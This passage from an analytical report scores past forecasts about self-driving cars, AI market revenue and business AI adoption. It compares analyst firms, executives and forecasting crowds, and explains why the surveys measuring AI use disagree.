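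Business Insider counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", according to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. This definition includes level 2 cars, which Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti were already selling. The forecast growth of 134% a year implies that there were about 140,000 such cars in 2015. Frost & Sullivan almost certainly used a different definition, because under this one its forecast would have allowed for almost no growth in five years. One firm also counted cars in use, while the other counted shipments.

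Business Insider's forecast almost certainly came true by its own definition. Carmakers were selling about 83 million vehicles a year, so 10 million was only about 2.4% of five years' sales. Well before the end of 2020, mass-market companies such as Toyota and Nissan were selling cars that could steer and control their speed at the same time. But the headline alone would have badly misled readers, because the cars carrying the American public without a driver at the end of 2020 numbered in the hundreds at most.

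The same report made two forecasts about more advanced cars. It wrongly predicted that "fully autonomous" cars, which would drive a whole journey but still have a person behind the wheel for legal reasons, would go on sale in 2019. It also predicted, correctly, that cars without any driver would not arrive in large numbers until well after 2020. Futurism reported that the 10 million figure covered only cars with a human operator.

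Frost & Sullivan's forecast of 180,000 cars was wrong, but whether it was too high or too low depends on which cars it counted. TransportGooru complained at the time that the source didn't make clear whether all of them would be level 4. The forecast was hundreds of times too high if they were, and more than 50 times too low if level 2 cars counted. The firm also thought that people were likely to commute in autonomous cars by 2025, which was wrong for nearly everyone.

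IHS Automotive, another analyst firm, made the most detailed forecast in June 2016, having raised its numbers because of a wave of investment by carmakers. Korosec (2016) reported in *Autonomous Car Sales Will Hit 21 Million by 2035, IHS Says* that IHS expected several thousand autonomous vehicles in the United States in 2020 and worldwide sales of nearly 600,000 in 2025, growing 43% a year until 2035.

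The American forecast came true about five years late. Waymo had only 1,500 cars in May 2025 and passed "several thousand" at some point in the next year and a half.

The forecast for 2025 was much less accurate. Waymo added about 2,500 to 3,000 cars in the 17 months to October 2026. If it had added 2,500 in 2025 alone, and all other companies worldwide had added five times as many combined, sales would have been 15,000 and the ratio error would be 40. The real error is probably larger.

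The forecast of 21 million for 2035 is not due yet. Korosec describes it in one place as the number of cars on the world's roads, but it matches yearly sales of 600,000 growing by 43% a year for ten years. To reach that figure from 15,000 in 2025, sales would have to more than double every year for a decade. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that Waymo aims for even faster growth for now, to five times its present fleet within 14 months. Keeping up such growth until 2035 would be much harder.

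### The dates that executives gave

Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017 about when self-driving cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none of those eighteen had come true by January 2026.

That count is worth testing because Brooks republishes the list to remind readers how strong the hype was, so he may have picked the boldest claims. He also has a strict view of what a self-driving car is. The table below applies two rules to twelve well-known forecasts from 2015 to 2017, keeping the original deadlines under both. The strict rule allows no remote staff. The looser rule allows remote staff and a service that covers only part of one city, and it accepts any company's cars if the forecast was about the industry in general.

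| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Tesla | Teslas drive hands-free on highways, from on-ramp to off-ramp | Summer 2015 | Missed | Missed |
| Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed | Missed |
| NuTonomy | A self-driving taxi service in Singapore | 2018 | Missed | Missed |
| NuTonomy | Services in ten cities | 2020 | Missed | Missed |
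| Google | Self-driving cars available to the public | 2020 | Missed | Came true |
| Toyota | Cars join and leave highways and change lanes without driver input | 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| Nissan | Cars handle city junctions and heavy traffic without the driver | 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| Audi | An Audi that really drives itself | 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| Huang, Nvidia | Fully autonomous cars on the road | October 2021 | Missed | Came true |
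| BMW | Cars drive themselves on highways and in cities | 2021 | Missed | Missed |
| Ford | High-volume level 4 vehicle in commercial operation | 2021 | Missed | Missed |
| Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed | Missed |

Most of these forecasts come from three lists compiled at the time: Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017), Quartz's version of the same article, and a running collection on the website Driverless Future.

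The looser rule raises the number of hits from zero to two out of twelve. Fortune (2016) reported Google's plan to introduce self-driving cars to the public by 2020, and Waymo did so less than three months before the deadline. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2017 that it would take no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road. His forecast was about the whole industry, so Waymo's taxis make it a hit too.

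If two in twelve is typical, about three of Brooks's eighteen would pass under the looser rule. His total of none is a little harsh, but his general point holds. Most of the others failed by a wide margin because they promised far more than a few cars in one suburb. Ford promised a high-volume vehicle. John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder, promised that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides across the country. That would be millions of rides a week, well above what Waymo's whole service provides today.

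Some forecasts missed by less. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that Musk expected hands-free highway driving by that summer. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, but the car could not take an off-ramp until an update in September 2016, and the driver still had to supervise. Toyota set a similar goal for 2020 and began selling such a system in Japan in April 2021, which also required the driver to watch the road.

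Zimmer also correctly predicted that the first autonomous cars would come with "a long list of restrictions", which many others left out. He expected the cars to drive slowly, avoid some kinds of weather and keep to certain roads. The taxi services did begin much like this, and eleven years after Musk's highway forecast, Waymo's cars have returned to surface streets.

The table omits GM because its best-known date did not come from a named person. According to Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars*, Reuters reported in 2017 that GM planned to put thousands of self-driving cars into test fleets with Lyft starting in 2018. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote that the company expected to be the first large carmaker to mass-produce fully autonomous vehicles, but she gave no year.

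Some companies began to back away from their forecasts long before the deadlines. Ford had planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but its new chief executive was already rethinking the plan in 2017, according to Wolf Street's *What Ford’s New Guy Said about the Future of Self-Driving Cars*. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. By 2019 he expected them to join the roads slowly.

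Musk, by contrast, predicted in April 2019 that a million Teslas with self-driving hardware would be on the road the next year, a forecast made too late for the tally. Brooks recalls in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the cars if a million Tesla robotaxis were working in 2020, and that he himself agreed to help. There were not a million Tesla robotaxis working that year.

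### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks made his own predictions about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it holds even if the event never happens. That makes it safer than predicting the year something will arrive, though many people at the time thought his dates were far too late.

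| Prediction | No earlier than | Verdict with remote staff allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Came true |
| A lane where such cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | 2024 | Came true |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Came true, narrowly |
| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Came true |
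| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet due |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of stops | 2032 | Wrong |

"Came true" here means that the event did not happen before the year Brooks gave. The third prediction is close because Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, less than three months before that year began. It opened in the suburbs of Phoenix, and Brooks had specified "a major US city", so the prediction counts as true. A scorer who treats greater Phoenix as one city would mark it false.

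His prediction about the ten cities was very accurate. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026, so his earliest date was only about a year early. He also predicted that package-delivery vehicles and garages where cars park themselves would arrive no earlier than 2023. Those two predictions cannot be scored, because companies ran small trials of both before then and he didn't specify how big a service had to be to count.

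Brooks's clear failure is his forecast for a taxi service that lets riders choose their stops. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before he had predicted one. He did not count it because people help the cars, and because Waymo does not stop everywhere a human driver would. In two dozen rides in 2025, it rarely dropped him right at his house.

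The second objection has some merit, since he did write "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. But passengers can choose destinations across a whole city, and human taxi drivers also sometimes stop round the corner.

The first objection is harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when Brooks reviewed his prediction about 50 cities and relaxed his definition to count services like Waymo's even if a remote person can intervene. He expects to win that prediction under either definition. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would lose it unless he relied on the choice of stops alone. A fair scorer has to use one definition for both. Brooks has made no clear mistake so far under the strict definition and the executives in the table have no successes, while under the looser one he has one clear mistake and they have two successes.

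Brooks has already declared the 50-city prediction correct, since Waymo would have to expand to several times as many cities in 2027 to prove it wrong. He is probably right, but his count of Waymo's cities slightly understates how close Waymo is to 50. The list of the 100 biggest American cities includes several suburbs, such as Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale near Phoenix, so one Waymo service area can cover several cities on the list.

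### The Wharton forecasting challenge

Executives and analysts rarely gave probabilities with their forecasts. In 2016, the Wharton business school at the University of Pennsylvania collected some with the help of Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Wharton asked 13 questions about electric and self-driving cars on a public website, and 1,530 people made more than 9,500 forecasts, according to the Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What’s Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*.

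Four questions concerned self-driving cars, and the crowd's final forecast was on the right side each time:

- It gave an 80% chance that a US state would pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on public roads before the end of 2016. California did so in September, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will any US state enact legislation that allows autonomous vehicles* (2016).
- It gave a 97% chance that Tesla's off-ramp update would come before November. Good Judgment Open's *When will Tesla release a software update that adds off-ramp capabilities* (2016) records the release on 21 September.
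- It gave no chance that Google would announce tests open to the public before 2017, in Good Judgment Open's *Before 2017, will Google announce that it will conduct public testing* (2016). Google announced them the following April.
- It gave a 1% chance that an Uber self-driving car would crash while driving itself with a member of the public on board, in Good Judgment Open's *Will an Uber self-driving car with a member of the public* (2016). There was no evidence of such a crash by the deadline.

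Together these forecasts have an almost perfect Brier score of about 0.01, but they are the crowd's last forecasts before each question closed, when the answer was often nearly known. Predicting on 31 December that Google will not announce something by midnight, for example, takes little skill.

The second challenge, from July 2017 to August 2018, is more informative because Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, described how opinion moved over the life of each question. Nearly 1,600 people took part. Eight of the 17 questions were about self-driving cars:

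| Question | The crowd's early view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle with Waymo, or lose, in their trade-secrets case by July 2018? | About 75% yes | Yes |
| Will the US president sign a law exempting more autonomous vehicles from safety standards before 2018? | About 70% no | No |
| How many copies will developers have made of Baidu's driving software by 30 March 2018? | Split between three ranges | 2,001 to 3,000 |
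| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public by July 2018? | About 75% yes | Yes, by the question's rule |
| Will GM test an autonomous car in New York City by April 2018? | About 70% yes | No |
| How many accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than 10 | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with its level 3 system by 20 July 2018? | Close to 0% yes | No |
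| How many companies will hold California permits for tests without a driver on 1 July 2018? | About 70% for one to three | None |

The crowd was too optimistic at first on three of these: GM's tests, the accidents and the permits. It was also very confident in its accident forecast. Many forecasters expected few accidents because there were few autonomous cars on the road and each crash would make all the other cars safer, but California received four accident reports in January alone.

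Unlike an executive who had announced a date, the participants could change their minds without embarrassment. Their confidence in GM's New York tests fell by half in early January 2018 and reached zero by the deadline. But all the questions ran for less than a year, so we don't know what the participants would have said in 2016 about Ford's promise for 2021.

The crowd's one clear failure on self-driving cars was its forecast about Waymo's driverless service. The probability it gave for yes fell from about 75% in November 2017 to 15% in early 2018, but in March the organisers ruled that the answer was yes. Their rule counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program, a group of selected testers, and allowed an employee in the car, but not in the driver's seat. On a plainer reading of "open to the public", the service did not arrive until October 2020.

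Nearly every forecaster gave a probability above 80% or below 20%. Such a split is odd among people who had all seen the same news, and it suggests that many of them disagreed about what would count as a launch. A forecast of 15% has a Brier score of 0.72 under the organisers' ruling, which counted a launch, and 0.02 under the plainer reading, which did not. The tally counts that forecast as a miss because the organisers had published their rule with the question.

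## Scoring the forecasts of AI spending and business adoption

Unlike the organisers of the Wharton challenges, firms that forecast the size of the AI market rarely publish their rules for judging whether a forecast was right. The only figure for checking a forecast often comes from the firm that made it.

### How analysts build a market forecast

An analyst starts by defining a category, such as AI software, hardware and services. The analyst then estimates this year's revenue in that category from sellers' accounts and interviews with buyers, chooses a yearly growth rate and compounds it:

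Forecast revenue = this year's revenue × (1 + growth rate)^(number of years)

IDC's *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge*, a press release from October 2016, put that year's revenue at nearly $8 billion and forecast growth of 55.1% a year until 2020. Four years of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by about 5.8 (1.551⁴), to about $46 billion, which is close to the $47 billion that IDC published.

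The AI market is hard to measure because companies add AI to products they already sell. Suppose an accounting program earns $100 million a year and its maker adds a feature that spots suspicious invoices. Analysts could reasonably count all of that $100 million as part of the AI market, or none of it.

AI revenue in a forecast's starting year is also hard to estimate, since few companies report their AI sales separately. An estimate can also count the same money more than once, such as when a bank pays a consultancy for a fraud-detection system and the consultancy pays a cloud company to run it. If the starting figure is double the true one, the forecast will be double the actual result even if the growth rate is exactly right.

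An error in the assumed growth rate compounds, so its effect on the forecast grows each year. At 45% a year instead of 55.1%, IDC's forecast would have been $35 billion. Over nine years, assuming 46% annual growth instead of 56% cuts the result nearly in half.

In *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, Chapple blames the growth rates. He argues that most analyst firms rely on what buyers expect to spend, which he considers unreliable. For example, some firms forecast growth of around 7% in IT services, although none of ten groups of suppliers was growing faster than 5%. Chapple was advertising a webinar on the subject, so he had a reason to make things sound bad. But he also quotes Michael Dornan, who worked at Gartner for 20 years. Dornan recalls reviewing a draft that lowered a forecast for the "umpteenth consecutive quarter" and suggesting that it might be better not to admit this.

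The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months, so we can compare buyers' expectations with what they did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, a trade news site. Growth of 25% every six months is 56% a year, almost exactly IDC's rate, while 14% is 30% a year. Over four years, a market would grow sixfold at the first rate but less than triple at the second. Spending could grow at a different rate from the share of firms using AI, but a forecaster who relied on such answers would have been far too optimistic.

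Firms were too optimistic at first, but Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, found that adoption then rose faster than firms expected for a while and has recently been close to their expectations. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, points out that firms correctly anticipated the faster growth of early 2025. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts firms' average error at no more than two percentage points, though that would have been a large error in 2023, when only about 4% of firms used AI. Firms' expectations seem to be a fair guide to the next six months but a poor basis for forecasts that compound growth over four years.

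### IDC's forecast for 2020

IDC's forecast closely matched its own later figure. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years*, published in August 2020, put spending for that year at $50.1 billion, for a ratio error of 0.94. The two press releases describe the category in the same words, so IDC did not obviously redefine it to fit the forecast. The later figure was itself partly a forecast, because more than four months of the year remained.

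The parts of the forecast were less accurate than the total. IDC expected $18.2 billion of spending on AI applications, the largest item, and later estimated it at $14.1 billion, a ratio error of 1.29, which is just outside the range that counts as true. It expected software as a whole to account for nearly half of spending, but the share was a little over a third, so spending on services and hardware must have been roughly a third higher than IDC expected. The total was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

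The forecast also looked more accurate because its target year happened to be 2020. The 2020 release implies that spending in 2019 was about $44 billion, while constant growth from the 2016 figures would have produced only $30 billion. Someone who scored the forecast a year early would probably have found it a third too low.

IDC also publishes a much broader series. *AI Sales Closing In on $500 Billion* reported IDC's forecast that AI revenue would reach $341.8 billion in 2021, up from an estimated $156.5 billion in 2020. IDC (2022) later put 2021 revenue at $383.3 billion, up 20.7%, which means that 2020 revenue was about $318 billion. IDC had evidently raised its 2020 estimate a great deal, so the apparent doubling in the article came from comparing an old figure for 2020 with a new one for 2021.

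The broader series includes programs that contain AI but would still work without it. These accounted for 87% of the AI software revenue that IDC counted for 2021. The series behind the 2016 forecast includes only applications that would not exist without AI.

Figures from a rival firm, Tractica, suggest the opposite. *Global Revenue for Enterprise Applications is Expected to Reach $107.3 Billion* (2019) put revenue at $7.6 billion for 2018 and forecast $107.3 billion for 2025. At a constant growth rate, revenue would have been about $16 billion in 2020.

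| Figure for 2020 | Amount | Ratio error of IDC's $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's narrow series, August 2020 | $50.1 billion | 0.94 |
| IDC's broad series, early estimate | $156.5 billion | 0.30 |
| IDC's broad series, implied in 2022 | About $318 billion | 0.15 |
| Tractica, implied in 2019 | About $16 billion | 2.9 |

The narrow series is the fairest test of what IDC meant. But IDC chose the definition and supplied both numbers, so the tally lists the forecast as unscorable, along with IDC's healthcare forecast. Someone who wanted to discredit the forecast could use the other rows to show that it was almost seven times too low or nearly three times too high.

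### Tractica's moving starting point

Tractica, a small market research firm, published its first forecast of business AI in August 2015. Its *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Are Quietly Penetrating a Wide Range of Enterprise Applications* gave a total of $43.5 billion for the ten years 2015 to 2024. Datamation, a technology news site, reported that the market would "reach $43.5 billion by 2024", as if this were a yearly figure. The next sentence of Datamation's article gave the correct yearly forecast for 2024, $11.1 billion, about a quarter as much.

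Tractica raised its forecast in a later edition, and again in October 2019:

| Edition | Starting figure | Forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | $202.5 million in 2015 | $11.1 billion in 2024 | 56% |
| Undated | $3.7 billion in 2017 | $80.7 billion in 2025 | 47% |
| October 2019 | $7.6 billion in 2018 | $107.3 billion in 2025 | 46% |

Another year of growth at the 2015 edition's rate would have taken the market to about $17 billion in 2025. Tractica therefore raised its 2025 forecast about sixfold in four years, even though it lowered the growth rate, because it started from higher figures. At constant growth, the 2015 edition implied revenue of about $0.5 billion in 2017, while the next edition put it at $3.7 billion. The ten-year total suggests that Tractica expected faster growth in the early years, so its original figure for 2017 may have been somewhat higher,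 but probably still far below $3.7 billion. The 2019 edition then put 2018 revenue about 40% above the level that the previous edition implied.

Tractica may have widened the category or found sales it had previously missed. The number of AI uses it analysed fell from nearly 300 in the undated edition to 167 in 2019 while its market estimate rose, so it had at least rearranged the uses. The undated edition, which included the calculation, sold for $4,500, or $995 with a password from a trade show.

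The forecast of $11.1 billion for 2024 was far too low. In IDC's narrow series, spending on AI-related IT services alone had already reached $14.5 billion in 2020. Its broader series suggests that businesses spent about $43.6 billion on AI services in 2020 and 2021 combined, as much as Tractica had expected them to spend on AI of every kind over ten years. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so Tractica's forecast was already failing before the boom in generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

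Company figures for 2024 support this conclusion. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business was bringing in more than $13 billion a year, more than Tractica had forecast for the whole world. Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre equipment in the year to January 2025, mostly for AI.

Tractica's forecast of $80.7 billion for 2025 can't be scored because it covered AI that businesses use, and no company reports that separately. The forecast was much too low if all AI chips count. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, but some of it came from people paying for ChatGPT for personal use. Adding up the companies' figures would also count some money several times, because OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Capital spending is an even worse test, because it measures what companies paid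 for buildings and equipment rather than how much AI they sold. TechInformed reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion this way in 2025. Tractica's forecasts stop in 2025, so the larger revenues that AI companies have reported in 2026 do not affect either verdict.

### Gartner's forecasts about business

Five of the ten predictions Gartner presented in October 2015 concerned AI in business, not counting its forecast about phone assistants. Gartner (2016) added two more that December about "smart machines", a term that covered machine learning and several related technologies.

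| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines write 20% of business content | 2018 | Wrong |
| A "robo-boss" supervises more than 3 million workers | 2018 | Came true |
| 45% of the fastest-growing companies have fewer employees than smart machines | 2018 | Cannot be scored |
| Digital assistants recognise customers by face and voice | End of 2018 | Cannot be scored |
| Software agents outside human control take part in 5% of all economic transactions | 2020 | Wrong |
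| 30% of large companies use smart machines | 2021 | Cannot be scored |
| Spending on consulting and integration for smart machines reaches nearly $29 billion | 2021 | Came true |

Nobody counted how much business content machines wrote in 2018, but we can estimate an upper limit for the United States. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms. Firms that used any of five AI technologies in production in 2017 employed about 18% of workers. If content is roughly proportional to staff, machines would have written only about 18% of it even if they had written everything at those firms. The survey may have missed simple software that fills templates with figures. Such software can produce a million short notes overnight, so counting documents instead of words might change the verdict. Machines write far more now, but nobody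 seems to have measured whether they have reached the forecast 20%.

The robo-boss forecast did better, although it sounds sillier. Gartner described software that would monitor workers through measures "directly tied to output and customer evaluation". Uber's app assigns trips to drivers, collects passengers' ratings and can cut off drivers whose ratings are too low. Uber had 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, enough to meet the target without counting any other company. Some people would object that the drivers were not employees, or that people at Uber wrote the rules, but Gartner wrote "workers" and its description fits the app well.

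The forecast about software agents was clearly wrong. Gartner excluded programs under human control, such as those that trade shares for banks, and counted only agents that would hold their own money, which accounted for far less than 5% of all transactions. The forecast about the fastest-growing companies can't be scored because Gartner did not define what counts as one smart machine, so a program running on fifty servers could count as one or as fifty. The prediction about recognising customers did not specify how many companies' assistants would have to recognise them.

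Whether the forecast that 30% of large companies would use smart machines by 2021 was right depends on what "large" means. McElheran and colleagues found that most firms with more than 5,000 employees already used some AI in 2017, so for them the forecast came true four years early. For firms with at least 250 employees, it was probably wrong. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts a newer Census survey in which no more than about 5% of these firms used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. The share reached 30% only in early 2026, after the Bureau had broadened the question to cover any business function. But *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 56% for 2021 from McKinsey's survey, which included organisations of all sizes.

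Gartner's forecast of spending on consulting and integration passes when scored against figures from its rival IDC, which put AI services at $24 billion in 2021, for a ratio error of 1.21. But Gartner seems to have been lucky. It estimated this spending at only $451 million in 2016, while IDC's figures imply at least $2 billion of AI services that year. If the two firms were measuring roughly the same thing, Gartner's starting figure was much too low, and its forecast growth rate of about 130% a year was high enough to make up for it.

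### Why surveys of business AI use disagree

In 2017, McKinsey's survey also reported much higher AI use than the Census Bureau's. It found that 20% of companies used AI, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, while the Census survey found that fewer than 6% did. The gap has since widened. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the Census survey for late October put the figure at 25.0% of American employers.

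A third measure is the share of businesses that pay for AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and covers only companies in Ramp's own transaction data, 55.9% of which paid for AI that month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). It misses firms that use only free tools and includes those that pay for subscriptions their staff rarely open.

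Company size explains part of the disagreement. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ over half of the workforce, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Census survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so it mostly leaves out small firms. McElheran and colleagues note that McKinsey, Deloitte and PwC did not claim their earlier surveys represented all companies.

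Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason two American surveys in late 2025 disagreed so much. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment too, but the share rose only to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI in spring 2026, less than half of the executives' figure, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

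Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions and the people who answer them. Wording alone can make a large difference. In September 2025, 10% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services, according to Goldschlag. Two months later the Bureau asked about use in any business function, and 17.3% said yes. In manufacturing, Allen found that the new question more than doubled the share of firms reporting AI use.

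People also disagree about how much use counts. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. An executive might count a firm as a user if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, while the person who fills in the Census form might not. Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Census respondents may not know whether their firms use it, and about one in ten chose "do not know" in late 2025.

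The right survey depends on the forecast. The Census survey is best for testing claims about the share of American companies using AI, but it is poor for claims about workers because most people work for large firms. For those claims, Allen recommends a survey of individuals, in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. McKinsey's figures are most useful for large organisations, and using them to score a forecast about "businesses" would be far too generous.

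Comparing years can be just as misleading, even within one series. McKinsey's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 47% in 2018, but in 2017 it had counted only companies that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 it counted any company that had built at least one AI capability into its processes or products. A 2017 forecast that AI use would double within a year would have come true largely because McKinsey changed its question. The Census Bureau's figures appear to show a fall in use, from almost 6% in 2017 to the 3.7% that *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) reports for September 2023. But the Bureau first asked about a list of specific technologies over a year, and later asked about AI over two weeks.

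The Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". It also changed the examples in the question and explained that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% with the new wording, so the new name does not seem to have changed the results much. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

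## Which kinds of forecaster did better

The tally covers 53 forecasts about voice assistants, medicine, driving and business spending. Fifteen cannot be scored, and ten of the other 38 came true on time. Each cell in the table below shows how many forecasts came true out of the number scored.

| Forecaster type | Capability | Deployment | Adoption | Market | All scored | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
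| Analyst firms | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 16 | 10 |
| Consultancies | – | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 2 |
| Company executives | 0 of 1 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 2 | – | 2 of 13 | 1 |
| AI researchers (Hinton) | 0 of 1 | – | – | – | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Independent forecasters (Brooks) | – | 4 of 5 | – | – | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Total | 0 of 3 | 7 of 17 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 10 of 38 | 15 |

Forecasts that came true late count as misses. The last column includes Juniper's forecast of the number of speakers in American homes and Accenture's forecast of the health AI market, because the verdicts on both depend on which data are used. Brooks predicted that taxis with a free choice of stops would arrive no earlier than 2032, which already counts as a miss because Waymo has since disproved it. The press has no row because journalists mostly passed on other people's forecasts. There is no labour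 column because Hinton never stated his labour forecast.

The table also omits the crowd in the Wharton challenges, because its questions closed within a year and some concerned laws or lawsuits. The crowd's early forecasts are the fairest to compare with those of the other forecasters. On the second challenge's eight questions about self-driving cars, the crowd was right early on about four, wrong about three and split on one.

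### What 38 forecasts can show

The results in the table don't show that analyst firms forecast better than executives. A quarter of the analysts' scored forecasts came true, compared with 15% of the executives', but one more correct forecast would have raised the executives' share to 23%. The 38 verdicts also amount to far fewer than 38 separate tests of judgement, because the forecasts overlap. Forrester, Juniper and OC&C all expected about half of homes to have a smart speaker, and most of the executives shared one view of how quickly self-driving cars would develop.

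The sample is also not random, because it includes only forecasts that attracted attention. Most of the dates that executives predicted come from lists that reporters compiled because the dates were striking.

The one result that holds despite these problems is that the forecasters other than Brooks were usually wrong. They got 6 of 33 forecasts right, or 18%. Eleven of their 27 misses would have to be counted as hits for half of the forecasts to be right, and only a few of the misses were close. If these forecasters were 80% sure of every forecast, their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.53, about twice the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

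### Hit rates that forecasters give themselves

Analyst firms report much better results. According to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*, Gartner reviewed 400 of its 1992 planning assumptions five years later and judged 71% of them accurate. Accuracy ranged from 68% for business applications to 73% for computer platforms and operating systems. CMO reported that in 2016 Gartner's Daryl Plummer claimed 78% accuracy for the firm's earlier predictions. Two years later he claimed 85%. Miller (2018), in *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2019 and Beyond*, adds that Plummer thought 85% was too high, because in his view a forecaster who makes no mistakes isn't trying hard enough.

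The tally shows how easily a lenient grader could reach such rates. Of its twelve Gartner forecasts, two came true, four missed and six cannot be scored, so Gartner was right on two of the six that can be scored. A lenient grader could count all six unscorable forecasts as hits, along with one of the misses, a forecast about satisfying conversation with computers that came true two years late. That would make nine hits out of twelve, or 75%. Nobody outside the firm knows whether it graded its forecasts this way.

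Different questions could also explain the gap, even without lenient grading. Computerworld checked forecasts from the mid-1990s and found that analysts had done very well on established subjects such as mainframes and storage, and worse where technology was changing quickly. IDC, for example, expected shipments of Novell's server software to grow by 25% in 1997, but they fell by 9.4%. Most of Gartner's 400 assumptions were probably routine advice to IT departments, while the tally contains Gartner's most noticed claims about a new technology, so 71% and two in six could both be accurate.

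Computerworld also found many predictions hard to grade. For example, analysts wrote that token ring, a type of office network, would keep losing market share, not that it was a dead end. Their prediction would be true whether token ring lost a tenth of its customers or nearly all of them.

Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* describes four hits and two misses, but gives neither a success rate nor the total number of predictions. One of the hits was a prediction that three out of four companies trying to build their own advanced systems of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) would fail. As evidence, Forrester cited a finding that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI, and estimated that spending on agents was doing about as badly. Neither figure measures failures among companies that built their own systems. Forrester was stricter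 about its prediction that the big cloud companies would miss their emissions goals while still improving on the year before. It recorded a miss because only the first half came true.

The most useful record of this kind is in the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field. In each edition, its editors make about ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grade them in the following edition and give a reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

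| Year of prediction | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Full hits only | Half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years, 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

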